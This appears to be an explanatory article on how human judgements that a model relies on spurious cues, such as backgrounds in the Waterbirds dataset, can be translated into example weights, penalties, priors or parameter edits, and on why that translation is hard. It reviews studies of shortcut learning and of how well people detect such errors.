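# Turning human judgements of model errors into training weights

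## What does it mean to turn a judgement about an error into a weight?

A machine learning model may give the right answer by relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Researchers call this kind of misleading cue a spurious feature. The model fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. A person who knows the subject can often see this happening and state the fault in one sentence, but a training procedure works only with numbers. Researchers have long worked on turning such sentences into numbers, under several names, including advice-taking, explanatory interactive learning and model editing.

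### A bird classifier that goes by the background

The best-known test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto new scenes. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird (a gull, a pelican, a mallard) or a landbird. In the training set they put about 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and about 95% of the landbirds in a forest, which gave these counts:

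| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. Learning what waterbirds look like would raise its score to 100%, a gain of only 240 images. The background is also easier to learn than the bird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the picture.

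Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two routes. It scores each answer with a loss, a number that is small when the model gave the correct label a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; the ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues used has about 25 million. A gradient step calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. Sagawa and colleagues computed each step from 128 images. On average, only about six of those would have shown a bird on the wrong background, so for nearly every image in a step, using the background lowered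 the loss just as well as using the bird.

The trained model had perfect accuracy on the training images and 97.3% average accuracy on new ones. That average weights each of the four groups by its share of the training data, so the rare groups hardly affect it. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, was 60.0%. The model must have used the bird to some extent, since a rule based only on the background would score zero on the rare combinations. But training on the 240 exceptions had not made it rely on the bird. A large network can memorise a few hundred images, so it can fit the training data as well by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions as by recognising the bird.

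The example still applies to newer models. Roder and Schweighofer retrained a ResNet50 in the ordinary way and measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy on that group fell to 33.4% when they removed the 240 exceptions from the training set. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images to text, without training them on Waterbirds. Both scored about 51% on the worst group.

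Someone who has recorded the backgrounds can find the fault by comparing accuracy across groups. Another way is to use a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced the model's output and usually appears as a highlight over the picture. The simplest kind uses a gradient again, but with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) explains that large gradient values mark the parts of the input that would change the output if someone changed them. If the highlight falls on the lake, the viewer has reason to suspect that the model is relying on the lake.

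### Four places where a number can enter

The viewer now holds a judgement of error: the classifier is going by the water, and it should not. A correction is that judgement in a form that training can use. Four parts of the training procedure can take it in, and one expression holds them all:

final parameters = Δ + the θ that minimises [ Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ) + λ · R(θ) − log p(θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training image i. The rest are the entry points:

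- wᵢ is an example weight, which sets how much image i counts.
- λ is a penalty coefficient, which sets how strongly an added term R(θ) counts against the ordinary loss. R measures something a person objects to, such as reliance on the background.
- p(θ) is a prior, a probability given to each setting of the parameters before the data count.
- Δ is a direct change to the parameters after training, or in place of further training.

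In the simplest form of training, every wᵢ equals 1, there is no R, the prior is flat and Δ is zero. In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) survey the same subject using three categories (changes to the dataset, the loss and the parameter space) and put priors in the last. Priors are worth keeping separate because, of the four numbers, only the prior represents a belief.

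Practitioners use the word "weight" for a network's parameters, the multipliers on training examples and the coefficients on loss terms, but these numbers are not interchangeable. An example weight of 2 makes an image count as if it appeared twice. A penalty coefficient of 2 may be overwhelming or negligible, depending on the units of the penalty R. Adding 2 to a parameter could reverse the model's answers or have no visible effect. A prior probability can't be set to 2, because probabilities can't exceed 1.

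**Example weights.** In a gradient step, the weight multiplies an image's contribution to the gradient. Sagawa and colleagues describe a common choice, the inverse of each group's frequency, which on Waterbirds gives every waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and every landbird on land about 1.4. A person decides how to divide the images into groups, and the weights are then calculated from the group sizes. *HypoLoop* (2026), a method for planning edits to trained models, derives its weights from the pattern of errors instead. If a model persistently overestimates, the plan can put more weight on the cases where its estimate was too high. The weights in each fit sum to one, so they set the relative importance of the errors, while separate terms control the size of the correction. Weighting also can't help a group that has no training examples. Roder and Schweighofer tried a method that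 shifts weight during training towards the group with the highest loss, and its worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 27.6% when the 240 exceptions were removed.

A penalty coefficient sets how much one quantity counts relative to another when the two have no common unit. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) penalised saliency on regions that people had judged irrelevant, using a coefficient of 200,000 on Waterbirds and 500 on another image set with the same kind of background problem. They chose these values by trying a wide range and seeing what performed well, so the 400-fold difference does not reflect how firmly people held their judgements.

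What R penalizes matters at least as much as its coefficient. A standard penalty on the overall size of the parameters does not specifically target reliance on backgrounds. When Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 in otherwise ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the model could no longer fit all the training data and the rare groups were the first it failed to fit.

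**Priors.** Suppose someone puts the odds at nine to one that the bird, and not the background, determines the label. The two hypotheses predict the same labels on the 4,555 ordinary images, so those images don't change the odds. If the bird hypothesis gives the label of a waterbird in a forest a probability of 0.95 and the background hypothesis gives it 0.05, one such image multiplies the odds by 19, and four multiply them by about 130,000. A prior therefore matters most where the data cannot distinguish the hypotheses. On Waterbirds that happens when the exceptions are missing, or when the model is flexible enough to memorise them.

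In practice, people have no opinions about individual network parameters, so priors on parameters usually express something cruder, such as a preference for small values. Such a prior can be equivalent to a penalty. For example, a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² is identical, up to a constant, to a penalty on the squared parameters with λ = 1/(2σ²). People's knowledge can still shape the prior indirectly. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure in which the practitioner shows someone an explanation of a model, times how long that person takes to predict the label, and adjusts the prior over models accordingly.

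Editing a parameter by hand makes sense when people know what it represents. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users which words it relied on to separate work messages from personal ones and let them adjust each word's importance. The parameters of an image network have no such labels, so someone has to find the responsible parts first. Lee and colleagues did this by collecting the image patches that most activated each neuron in a late layer of the Waterbirds classifier and asking people whether the patches showed the bird's body. They removed the 1,034 neurons that failed this test and retrained the final layer. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that an edit that needed only ten cleaned images greatly reduced reliance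 on the background.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models in *SWEET*. For each model, they took up to 20 pairs of maths problems, identical except that one problem in each pair had an irrelevant condition added, and located the components whose activity shifted when the condition was present. They then altered the parameters of those components to stop them contributing to the shift. Accuracy on problems with irrelevant conditions rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points across five models. The only human judgement is that the added condition does not matter, and the method computes every number after that.

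### From noticing to changed behaviour

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", even by someone who knew little or nothing about its workings. He contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting the weights it gave to different features of a position. McCarthy thought this sort of learning could produce only simple changes that the programmer had anticipated. He also argued that a small change in behaviour that is easy to describe at a high level has no simple counterpart in a nerve net. This is still an obstacle, since following an instruction as simple as "ignore the background" would mean altering millions of parameters. McCarthy's program would avoid having to translate statements into weights by storing them as sentences and reasoning with them.

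Prompting a present-day model comes close to that idea. Roder and Schweighofer gave Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, pictures from Waterbirds and told it to ignore the background. It reached 70.6% accuracy on the worst group, and did significantly worse without the instruction. The instruction changed none of the model's parameters, and the model still got roughly three in ten pictures in that group wrong.

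When a correction has to go into a model's parameters, it passes through several steps, and information can be lost at each one. A person notices the error and describes it, someone turns the description into a number, the number produces an update, and the update changes the model's behaviour. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces an early version of this process to work by Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues around 1980, which had five steps: receive the advice, represent it internally, make it usable, integrate it with what the system already has, and judge its value.

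It is hard to notice that a model relies on the background when a background rule gives the correct label on 95% of the training images. A person who sees only the labels has nothing to object to on those images. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) therefore build the correction loop in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* around showing the user an explanation with each prediction, though people may still misjudge the cue.

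A statement about an error records only part of the person's judgement. "It is going by the water" leaves out how sure the speaker is, whether a reflection on the bird's breast counts as water, and whether habitat should ever count as evidence, as it does for birdwatchers. It also leaves out what the model should use instead. Friedrich and colleagues observe that the right reason is generally harder to know than the wrong one, partly because the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part. The recording format can lose more of the judgement. Lee and colleagues asked two people a single yes-or-no question about each highlighted picture and left the picture out of the correction when the two disagreed.

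Someone then has to choose the number, often not the person who made the judgement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a public official who wants a model's estimate of a project's chance of funding to rise with population size. A practitioner could add or remove data, add a penalty, or restrict the model to parameter settings that satisfy the rule. The official has expressed no view on these options, and Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the right change.

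A weight may also fail to produce an update. Sagawa and colleagues tested their method, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group, on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Under standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without the method. The network had already fitted almost every training image, so the losses were close to zero and remained so even when multiplied by a large weight.

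Finally, the parameters can change while the behaviour stays the same. A penalty on a saliency map acts on the map, and *Right for the Right Reasons* makes its argument conditional on explanations describing the model faithfully. If they do not, training can move the map's highlight onto the bird while the classifier still relies on the lake. Detecting this requires pictures in which the background suggests the wrong kind of bird. Sagawa and colleagues could put half of each kind of bird on each background in their test set because they had made the pictures, and they note that they could not do the same for their other datasets.

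## Why is there no single correct translation?

Even if a person is right that a classifier relies on the background, that judgement doesn't determine what number to use in training. The same request for a correction can require a penalty coefficient of 1 in one setup and 9,900 in another. A correction can also satisfy the request exactly without changing any of the model's answers. These effects can be explained using small linear models, and many of them have also appeared in experiments on larger networks.

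### Reliance can move to another cue

Suppose a model scores each picture as 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × background. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird in a forest scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model classifies it as a landbird.

Suppose a third feature, the blueness of the picture, always has the same value as the background and starts with a weight of zero. If someone forces the background weight to zero and refits the model, the model can recover its old predictions exactly by giving blueness a weight of 0.6. The waterbird in the forest would then still score −0.2.

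When a misleading feature is removed, part of its weight may go to a legitimate feature if one is available. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example with three legitimate features and two misleading ones. In the only training example, the first legitimate feature and both misleading ones equal 1, the other two legitimate features equal 0, and the target is 2. Many sets of weights fit, and Khani and Liang take the one with the smallest sum of squares, because gradient descent tends to end there. It gives a weight of 2/3 to each of the three features that equal 1 and no weight to the other two. Removing one of the misleading features raises the two remaining nonzero weights to 1 each, so half of the freed weight goes to the first legitimate feature and half to the other misleading one. Khani and Liang saw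 a mild version of this in a classifier that predicted from celebrity portraits whether someone was wearing lipstick. When they removed hair colour as a cue, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

The effect can be much larger. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a set of pictures labelled by the car's body type (urban or country). Two cues, the background and an object beside the car such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label 95% of the time. They trained models with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group, and varied which cues they had labelled. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't match the label.

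| Training | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Four methods that used labels for one cue increased the loss from the other cue by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection in which many pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Retraining on restyled pictures makes a model rely less on texture, but it also strengthened the watermark's effect. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the retraining and by 36 points after it.

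A larger loss on one group does not prove that the model relies more on the other cue. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, still described the effect of their interaction as unknown. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) has since derived a rule for a simplified linear model in which each feature has a strength. The model is correct if the combined strength of the features that point to the right answer is greater than that of the features that point to the wrong one.

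Suppose the bird has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 2. A picture with the wrong background and the right watermark totals 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the model gets it right. Once a correction removes the watermark's influence, the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model gets it wrong. Its reliance on the background hasn't changed, but the watermark no longer cancels out the background. The same correction improves the total for the worst case, where both cues are wrong, from −3 to −1.

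Alavi tested this on Waterbirds-style pictures with an added watermark, varying a cue at random during training to remove its influence. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was wrong. Removing the watermark's influence lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was wrong. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction and 98.2% with both. The UrbanCars results may partly reflect the same loss of cancellation, since the last column of the table improves even when only one cue has labels. A partial correction can therefore be worth making, but the model will get some pictures wrong that it used to get right.

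Text gives a model many more features to shift its reliance to. In a widely used set of sentence pairs, 2,368 training examples containing the word "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) calculated example weights to even out such links for thousands of words at once. The weights reduced the links between single words and labels but strengthened those between pairs of adjacent words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased but still showed strong evidence of the original bias. Serrano and colleagues concluded that flexible models can recover the old associations from these more complex features.

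Knowing all the cues in advance helps a lot. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each known type of cue and combined them, which cut the three losses on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But a person who objects to the background has named only one cue, and may not know what else in the picture the model could use instead. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests only check whether a model avoids cues researchers already know about.

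### "Less" has no unit

Suppose now that no substitute exists, and the person asks the model to rely on the background less. Ridge regression is the simplest setting in which to turn this into a number. It chooses a weight w that minimises Σ(y − wx)² + λw², the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If x is standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1), Σx² equals the number of examples n, and so

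w = w₀ × n / (n + λ)

where w₀ is the weight without a penalty. The result depends on n, and also on whether the software adds up the errors, halves the sum (a common convention) or averages them. With w₀ = 0.6 and λ = 100, the fitted weights are:

| Loss | n = 100 | n = 900 | n = 9,900 | λ that halves the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.300 | 0.540 | 0.594 | n |
| Half the sum | 0.200 | 0.491 | 0.588 | n/2 |
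| Average | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 |

The same coefficient nearly eliminates the background in one row and barely reduces it in another. Practitioners usually choose the coefficient by trial and error, and Lee, Payani and Chau arrived this way at values that differed by a factor of 400 for two sets of pictures. Example weights have a related problem, because their influence can fade during training.

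Under a summed loss, a fixed penalty gets weaker as the dataset grows. That makes sense if the penalty represents a prior belief, which should yield to evidence, but less sense if it represents a correction. Ten thousand more photographs of ducks on lakes repeat the misleading pattern in the first hundred and give no new reason to trust the background, yet they gradually undo a penalty on using it. Sample size matters even when someone removes a cue outright. Khani and Liang trained models to read the left-hand digit in pairs of handwritten digits, where the right-hand digit usually matched it. The difference in accuracy between models with and without the right-hand digit shrank as the training set grew.

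Even an instruction to halve the weight would not specify how much the answers should change. In the model with weights of 0.4 on shape and 0.6 on background, cutting the background weight by 30% to 0.42 changes no answers, because it is still larger than the shape weight, but cutting it by 35% to 0.39 corrects the answer for every picture in which the two features disagree. This assumes that the shape weight stays at 0.4, as it would if the two features were uncorrelated. The person might have been asking for a smaller weight, fewer wrong answers or less confidence in the wrong ones, and each request leads to a different coefficient.

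### Many models fit the same explanation

People often judge a model from an explanation of one prediction. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) note in *LIMEADE* that such an explanation typically fits more than one complex model, so a corrected explanation does not determine a single corrected model.

One kind of explanation sets each part of the picture to zero in turn and records how far the score falls. Model A is the one above, 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × background. Model B is the same except that it responds only to water and treats land as zero.

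| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Landbird on land | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.4 |
| Landbird on water | 0.2 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) |

For the waterbird on water, both models have the explanation "bird 0.4, background 0.6", so a person would make the same objection to both. But model A needs to change its response to both land and water, while model B needs to change only its response to water.

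The correction is no easier to determine if the person specifies the explanation they want, such as "bird 1, background 0". Model C takes the shape score and subtracts 1.2 whenever the background is land. For any waterbird on water, it gives the requested explanation. Yet it scores a waterbird in a forest at 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and classifies it as a landbird. Showing the person some pictures with land backgrounds would expose this fault, but other models could have faults that appear only in pictures the person has not seen.

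Inspecting the weights does not remove the ambiguity either. In Khani and Liang's example with two misleading features, each misleading feature is a combination of the three legitimate ones. We can therefore rewrite the model to put no weight on the misleading features and still make identical predictions, by giving the legitimate features weights of 2, −2 and −2. The true weights are 2, 2 and 2, so the rewritten model uses two legitimate features in the wrong direction.

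"Stop using earrings" could mean that changing the earrings must not change the answer, or that the model should also lose whatever it inferred from earrings about the rest of the face. Khani and Liang built models of both kinds for the lipstick task. Their original model averaged 83.5% accuracy, but only 66.7% if someone could set the earring feature to its least favourable value. A model trained without the feature scored 82.5% whether or not the earrings were changed. They then trained a third model without the feature, using the original model's predictions on 50,000 unlabelled portraits as additional labels, and it scored 83.2% either way. Both new models comply with the instruction, but only the third keeps some of what the original inferred from earrings.

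More data of the same kind would not show which model is right. Alavi points out that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data. A person's judgement may supply that information, but a verdict on a single explanation leaves much of it out.

### Some misleading cues are also necessary

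The instruction "ignore it" suits a cue that has nothing to do with the answer, but many cues in language affect the answer in combination with other words. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to answer "contradiction" when there is a negation, and to answer that the second sentence follows when it repeats most of the words in the first. Both habits lead to errors, but a model still has to take the word "not" into account to do the task.

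Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of a cue:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the cue and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that putting in the cue would produce the label.

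They define a cue's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, so a cue can be both highly spurious and highly necessary. To estimate necessity, they used a language model to replace the cue in 20 randomly sampled examples, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlapping words and 0 for punctuation. With 20 examples, a 95% interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the sample is large enough to separate negation and overlap from punctuation, but too small to rank them against each other.

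One of their artificial tasks shows why removing a necessary cue does harm. The input is a sequence of symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol "2" appears, but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, a model that looks only for the "2" gets half the answers right, no better than guessing, and so does a model that cannot detect the "2". Only a model that combines both facts gets every answer right. A penalty that drives reliance on the "2" to zero therefore replaces one useless model with another, and no value of the coefficient expresses the real request, which is to use the cue together with its context.

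Joshi and colleagues found the same thing in RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on natural language inference. They repeatedly deleted from its internal representations whatever allowed a simple classifier to detect the cue. After about 300 rounds, information about word overlap had largely disappeared, and accuracy had dropped significantly on high-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Deleting information about punctuation had no significant effect on accuracy.

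Balancing the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label is a gentler correction and generally helps with both types of cue. But a necessary cue remains in the model's representations. After balancing, a score for how easily a classifier can extract the cue from those representations fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for punctuation but hardly changed for overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. Someone who tested the correction by looking for the cue inside the model would wrongly conclude that it had failed for overlap.

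It is also hard to measure how far a model over-relies on a cue that it needs for the task. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of ordinary sentence pairs that have high word overlap but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. It was right on only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require the model to understand constructions that are rare in its training data, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors have other causes. A practitioner who set the strength of a correction by the error rate would choose very different values depending on which test they used.

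Deciding whether a cue matters takes knowledge of the task. Counting how often the cue and a label occur together is not enough, because Eisenstein (2022) shows with a small artificial grammar that a cue can correlate with the label even when changing the cue would leave the label the same.

### Some cues are easier to learn than others

The size of the correction also depends on how strongly the model already tends to rely on the cue. In experiments from 2026, researchers measured this by training language models on data in which two features always occurred together. In one case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to separate Spanish code from English prose, so either the language or the type of text was enough to classify every training passage correctly. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

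They repeated this with 37 features in 663 pairs and gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model will follow the stronger feature, measured in nats (the natural logarithm of the odds). Strengths calculated from all pairs but one predicted the winner of the left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest.

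Suppose a correction adds 10 nats in favour of the intended feature. If the misleading cue was 5 nats stronger than that feature before the correction, the model then follows the feature by a margin of 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1. If the cue was 15 nats stronger, the model still follows the cue, at the same odds. A person could give the same judgement in both cases, with the same wording and confidence.

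The researchers tried a correction of roughly this size. They added a third kind of passage, such as English code, to the two already in the training data, and labelled it according to the weaker feature. This shifted nearly every pair by 10 to 20 nats in the intended direction. The shift was enough for the model to classify the fourth, unseen kind correctly in 69% of cases, but the correction failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

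In a separate test with smaller numbers of counterexamples, their absolute number mattered but their share of the training data did not. Example weights may therefore have limited effect, because they increase the counterexamples' share of the loss without adding new ones. Serrano and colleagues similarly suspected that, in their own results, giving a few unusual sentences more weight could not make up for their lack of variety.

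Strength also depends on the training method. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. Probes and fine-tuned models ranked the 37 features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but hardly affected the probes. These results need some caution because AI agents carried out most of the experiments. The researcher who designed them gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

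Image models also learn some cues sooner than others. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the training data, the model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This timing affects Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. When the brief training lasted one pass, the method reduced the accuracy drop caused by a wrong background from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the drop caused by a wrong object from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

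## How reliable is a person's sense that a model uses the wrong cue?

The difficulties described so far arise even when a person judges a model correctly, which people often fail to do. Correcting a model takes three separate abilities: spotting that something is wrong, naming the cue responsible, and saying how much that cue should count. In experiments, people recognise relevant words fairly well but are much worse at working out from a highlighted picture what an image model relies on. There is little evidence that they can judge how large a correction should be.

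### Spotting that something is wrong

A visual question answering system takes a picture and a question and returns a short answer. Developers often add an attention map, a kind of saliency map that highlights the regions the system weighted most. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked workers to predict whether such a system would answer correctly, and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Workers who saw only the picture and the question were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for those who also saw the map. Workers with the map expected a correct answer on 63% of the questions the system got right and on 50% of those it got wrong.

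The workers tended to trust the system when it highlighted the relevant object. But a system can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. When this one was asked what kind of truck was in a picture, it highlighted the truck but answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck. Ray and colleagues compared the highlights with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so the workers were relying on a sign that carried almost no information about whether the answer was right.

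Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the system's failures and highlighted the regions behind those predictions. Adding these error maps to improved attention maps raised the workers' accuracy to about 60%. In one version, workers recognised 60% of the wrong answers, up from 49% with no maps, but their accuracy on the right answers fell from 64% to 60%. Some of the improvement therefore came from workers being more suspicious of answers in general.

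Seeing a model's exact formula can make its errors harder to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the model's predictions. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who did not.

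People could see the cause of the error, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how odd the apartment was. Anchoring on a figure already on the screen may also have contributed. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave better estimates than people who had one.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) planted a misleading cue by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier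 for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They were in two groups, only one of which was warned about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
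| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores (which measure how far an answer depends on something like stripes) lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point. This is a sign of some unease, but the rating only fell to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The warning also lowered the ratings of sound models in two of the four rows, so it made people more suspicious but not always better at telling faulty models from sound ones. However, a few changed answers can move a median on a five-point scale by a whole point.

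### Naming the cue

The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a model uses stripes to recognise zebras, someone collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the model's activations on the two sets, which gives a direction in the activations that represents "striped". The concept score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for "zebra". The method can only test concepts that someone has already thought of.

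Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could name a model's main cue from saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed which cue each one relied on. Fifty crowdworkers then looked at sets of four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

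These workers didn't have to come up with the cue, because the questions named both candidates. The maps caused at least part of the problem. Kim and colleagues used two types of map, and whenever one type led people to the right cue, the other did not. The workers were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right, so giving more weight to confident answers would not have helped.

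A saliency map can also lead people to object to a cue that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Maps from a simple gradient method scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for a model that did not, so a viewer could wrongly object to the tag in the second model's maps.

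People do better with words. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones used five text-sorting tasks, such as separating posts about baseball from posts about hockey. For each task, they found the 20 most informative words or phrases in a large labelled collection and mixed them with much less informative ones. Eight people, six of them graduate students, saw these one at a time, before reading any of the documents, and marked the ones they thought relevant. They found 65% of the top 20, and 58% of their choices were in the top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%. People took about 3 seconds to judge a word and 14 seconds to judge a document.

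People did not have this advantage on every topic. For news about Hurricane Mitch, they found 56% of the top words and the classifier found 65%. Raghavan and colleagues ranked words by information gain, which measures how much a word's presence reduces uncertainty about the label. A misleading cue also scores well on this measure. If the Waterbirds pictures had written descriptions, "lake" would rank near the top. The study therefore shows that people can recognise words that go with a topic, but not that they can tell which of those words make the label right.

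Das, Stumpf and colleagues studied 43 end users who told a text classifier which features went with which label and could add their own features. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) summarises the results. Feature labels from an ideal labeller, who knew from the data which features were most informative, made the classifier learn faster and perform better. Feature labels from real users helped less, and some algorithms that used feature labels did worse than algorithms that ignored them. The benefit therefore depends on both the people who supply the labels and how well the algorithm handles imperfect ones.

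### Saying how much a cue should count

When people object to a cue, they often say which way its influence should change but not by how much. Kim and colleagues consulted a doctor about a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate. The concept scores showed that a certain kind of aneurysm had a large influence on the model's "mild" grade, although these aneurysms are a sign of more advanced disease. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise them for the mild grade. She had spotted the error and named a plausible cause, but she did not say how much to reduce the aneurysms' influence.

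When people do have to give an amount, their corrections can make a model's predictions less accurate. In the first two pricing experiments, participants priced ordinary apartments more accurately with a model than without one, but their estimates were still less accurate on average than the model's predictions.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are poor at giving features numerical weights, so they asked people only whether to keep or delete each word in a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In their first experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged 56 words. Each word appeared beside an invented score for how well the model would do with and without it. The word's emotional strength influenced the workers' decisions about three times as much as the score did.

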